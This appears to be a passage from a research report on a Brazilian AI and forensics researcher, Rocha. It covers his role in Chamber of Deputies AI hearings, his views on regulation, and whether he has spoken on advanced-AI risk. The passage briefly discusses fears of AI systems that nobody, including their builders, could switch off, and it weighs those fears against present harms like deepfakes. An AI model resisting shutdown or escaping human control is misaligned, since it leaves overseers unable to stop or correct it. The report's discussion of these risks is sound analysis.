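People from companies made up 33.1% of the speakers at the hearings and people from the technical and scientific community 15%, according to *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025). That analysis doesn't name the people it quotes, so it can't show whether Rocha took part. The Chamber's own summaries would be a better place to look because they name speakers, as *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes) does for the session of 16 September 2025.

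What he has said elsewhere bears on two open questions in the hearings. The first is whether Brazil should give priority to national infrastructure or to global integration, and his joint position with Borin leans towards national infrastructure. The second is whether the law should regulate the large general-purpose models or only the systems that companies build on them. The argument that AI is political from the design stage onwards seems to support covering the models too. Neither inference is firm enough to show that he supports any particular clause.

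### Does he worry about advanced AI?

Some researchers fear that AI systems much more capable than today's could cause very large-scale harm, or that people could lose control of them. This became a public controversy in March 2023, when an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nakagawa (2023) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter understated the danger. Yudkowsky wanted to shut everything down and considered human extinction the most obvious outcome in the circumstances.

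The search found no comment by Rocha on the letter, or on artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. Anderson Rohe, who wrote an article on superintelligence for the software association ABES, is a different person. Rocha contributed suggestions to the Jornal da Unicamp article, which placed much of AI's future among the things "we do not know that we do not know". That opinion is the author's, though Rocha's help shows some interest in AI's longer-term effects.

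Rocha's remark that AI sometimes doesn't let people choose could be mistaken for a warning about advanced AI. He was describing a kind of loss of control, but the bank in the loan example can switch off its program at any time. The fear about advanced AI is that nobody could switch it off, including the company that built it. The two kinds of loss of control might be connected if institutions handed over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer manage without them. Rocha has not made that connection in his recorded remarks.

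Rocha's silence on the dangers of advanced AI is weak evidence that he dismisses them. His Unicamp page does not list the subject among his research areas, and journalists mostly call him about suspicious videos, especially before elections. By his own count, he has also given more than 230 invited talks, few of which are available as text, and the one on the century ahead could easily have covered advanced AI. The Brazilian debate doesn't push him to take a position, since loss of control was not among the main topics that Rodrigues and colleagues identified in the hearings. For the same reasons, one can't assume that he is privately worried. He describes deepfakes and scams more fully than any other harms, but he hasn't compared present harms with future ones on record, so one can't say that he ranks present harms first.

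The best argument for putting present harms first is that they already have victims, and one can measure whether a remedy works. Viral AI-made fakes, for example, were already spreading in Brazil months before the October 2026 election. Warnings about superintelligence concern systems that don't exist yet, and they can serve commercial interests. Bernardo (2025), in *Entre Utopias e Distopias*, argues that AI executives use exaggerated stories about it as marketing. The best argument against is that some mistakes may leave no chance to learn from them. Even the detectors from Rocha's laboratory still do much worse on unfamiliar fakes. Society can survive a missed deepfake and improve the detector, but might not get a second try with a system nobody could stop. Choices made now may also be hard to undo. Lula said in August 2026 that there was no way back from the age of AI, and the infrastructure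 Brazil is planning will probably run far more capable systems than today's. The marketing argument is fair but limited, since a claim can help sales and still be true, and the 2023 letter was a request for companies to stop training their best products. Present harms are clearly the sensible priority for a forensics laboratory, but a government can pay for work on both, and the damage from fakes is not a good reason for it to ignore the larger danger.
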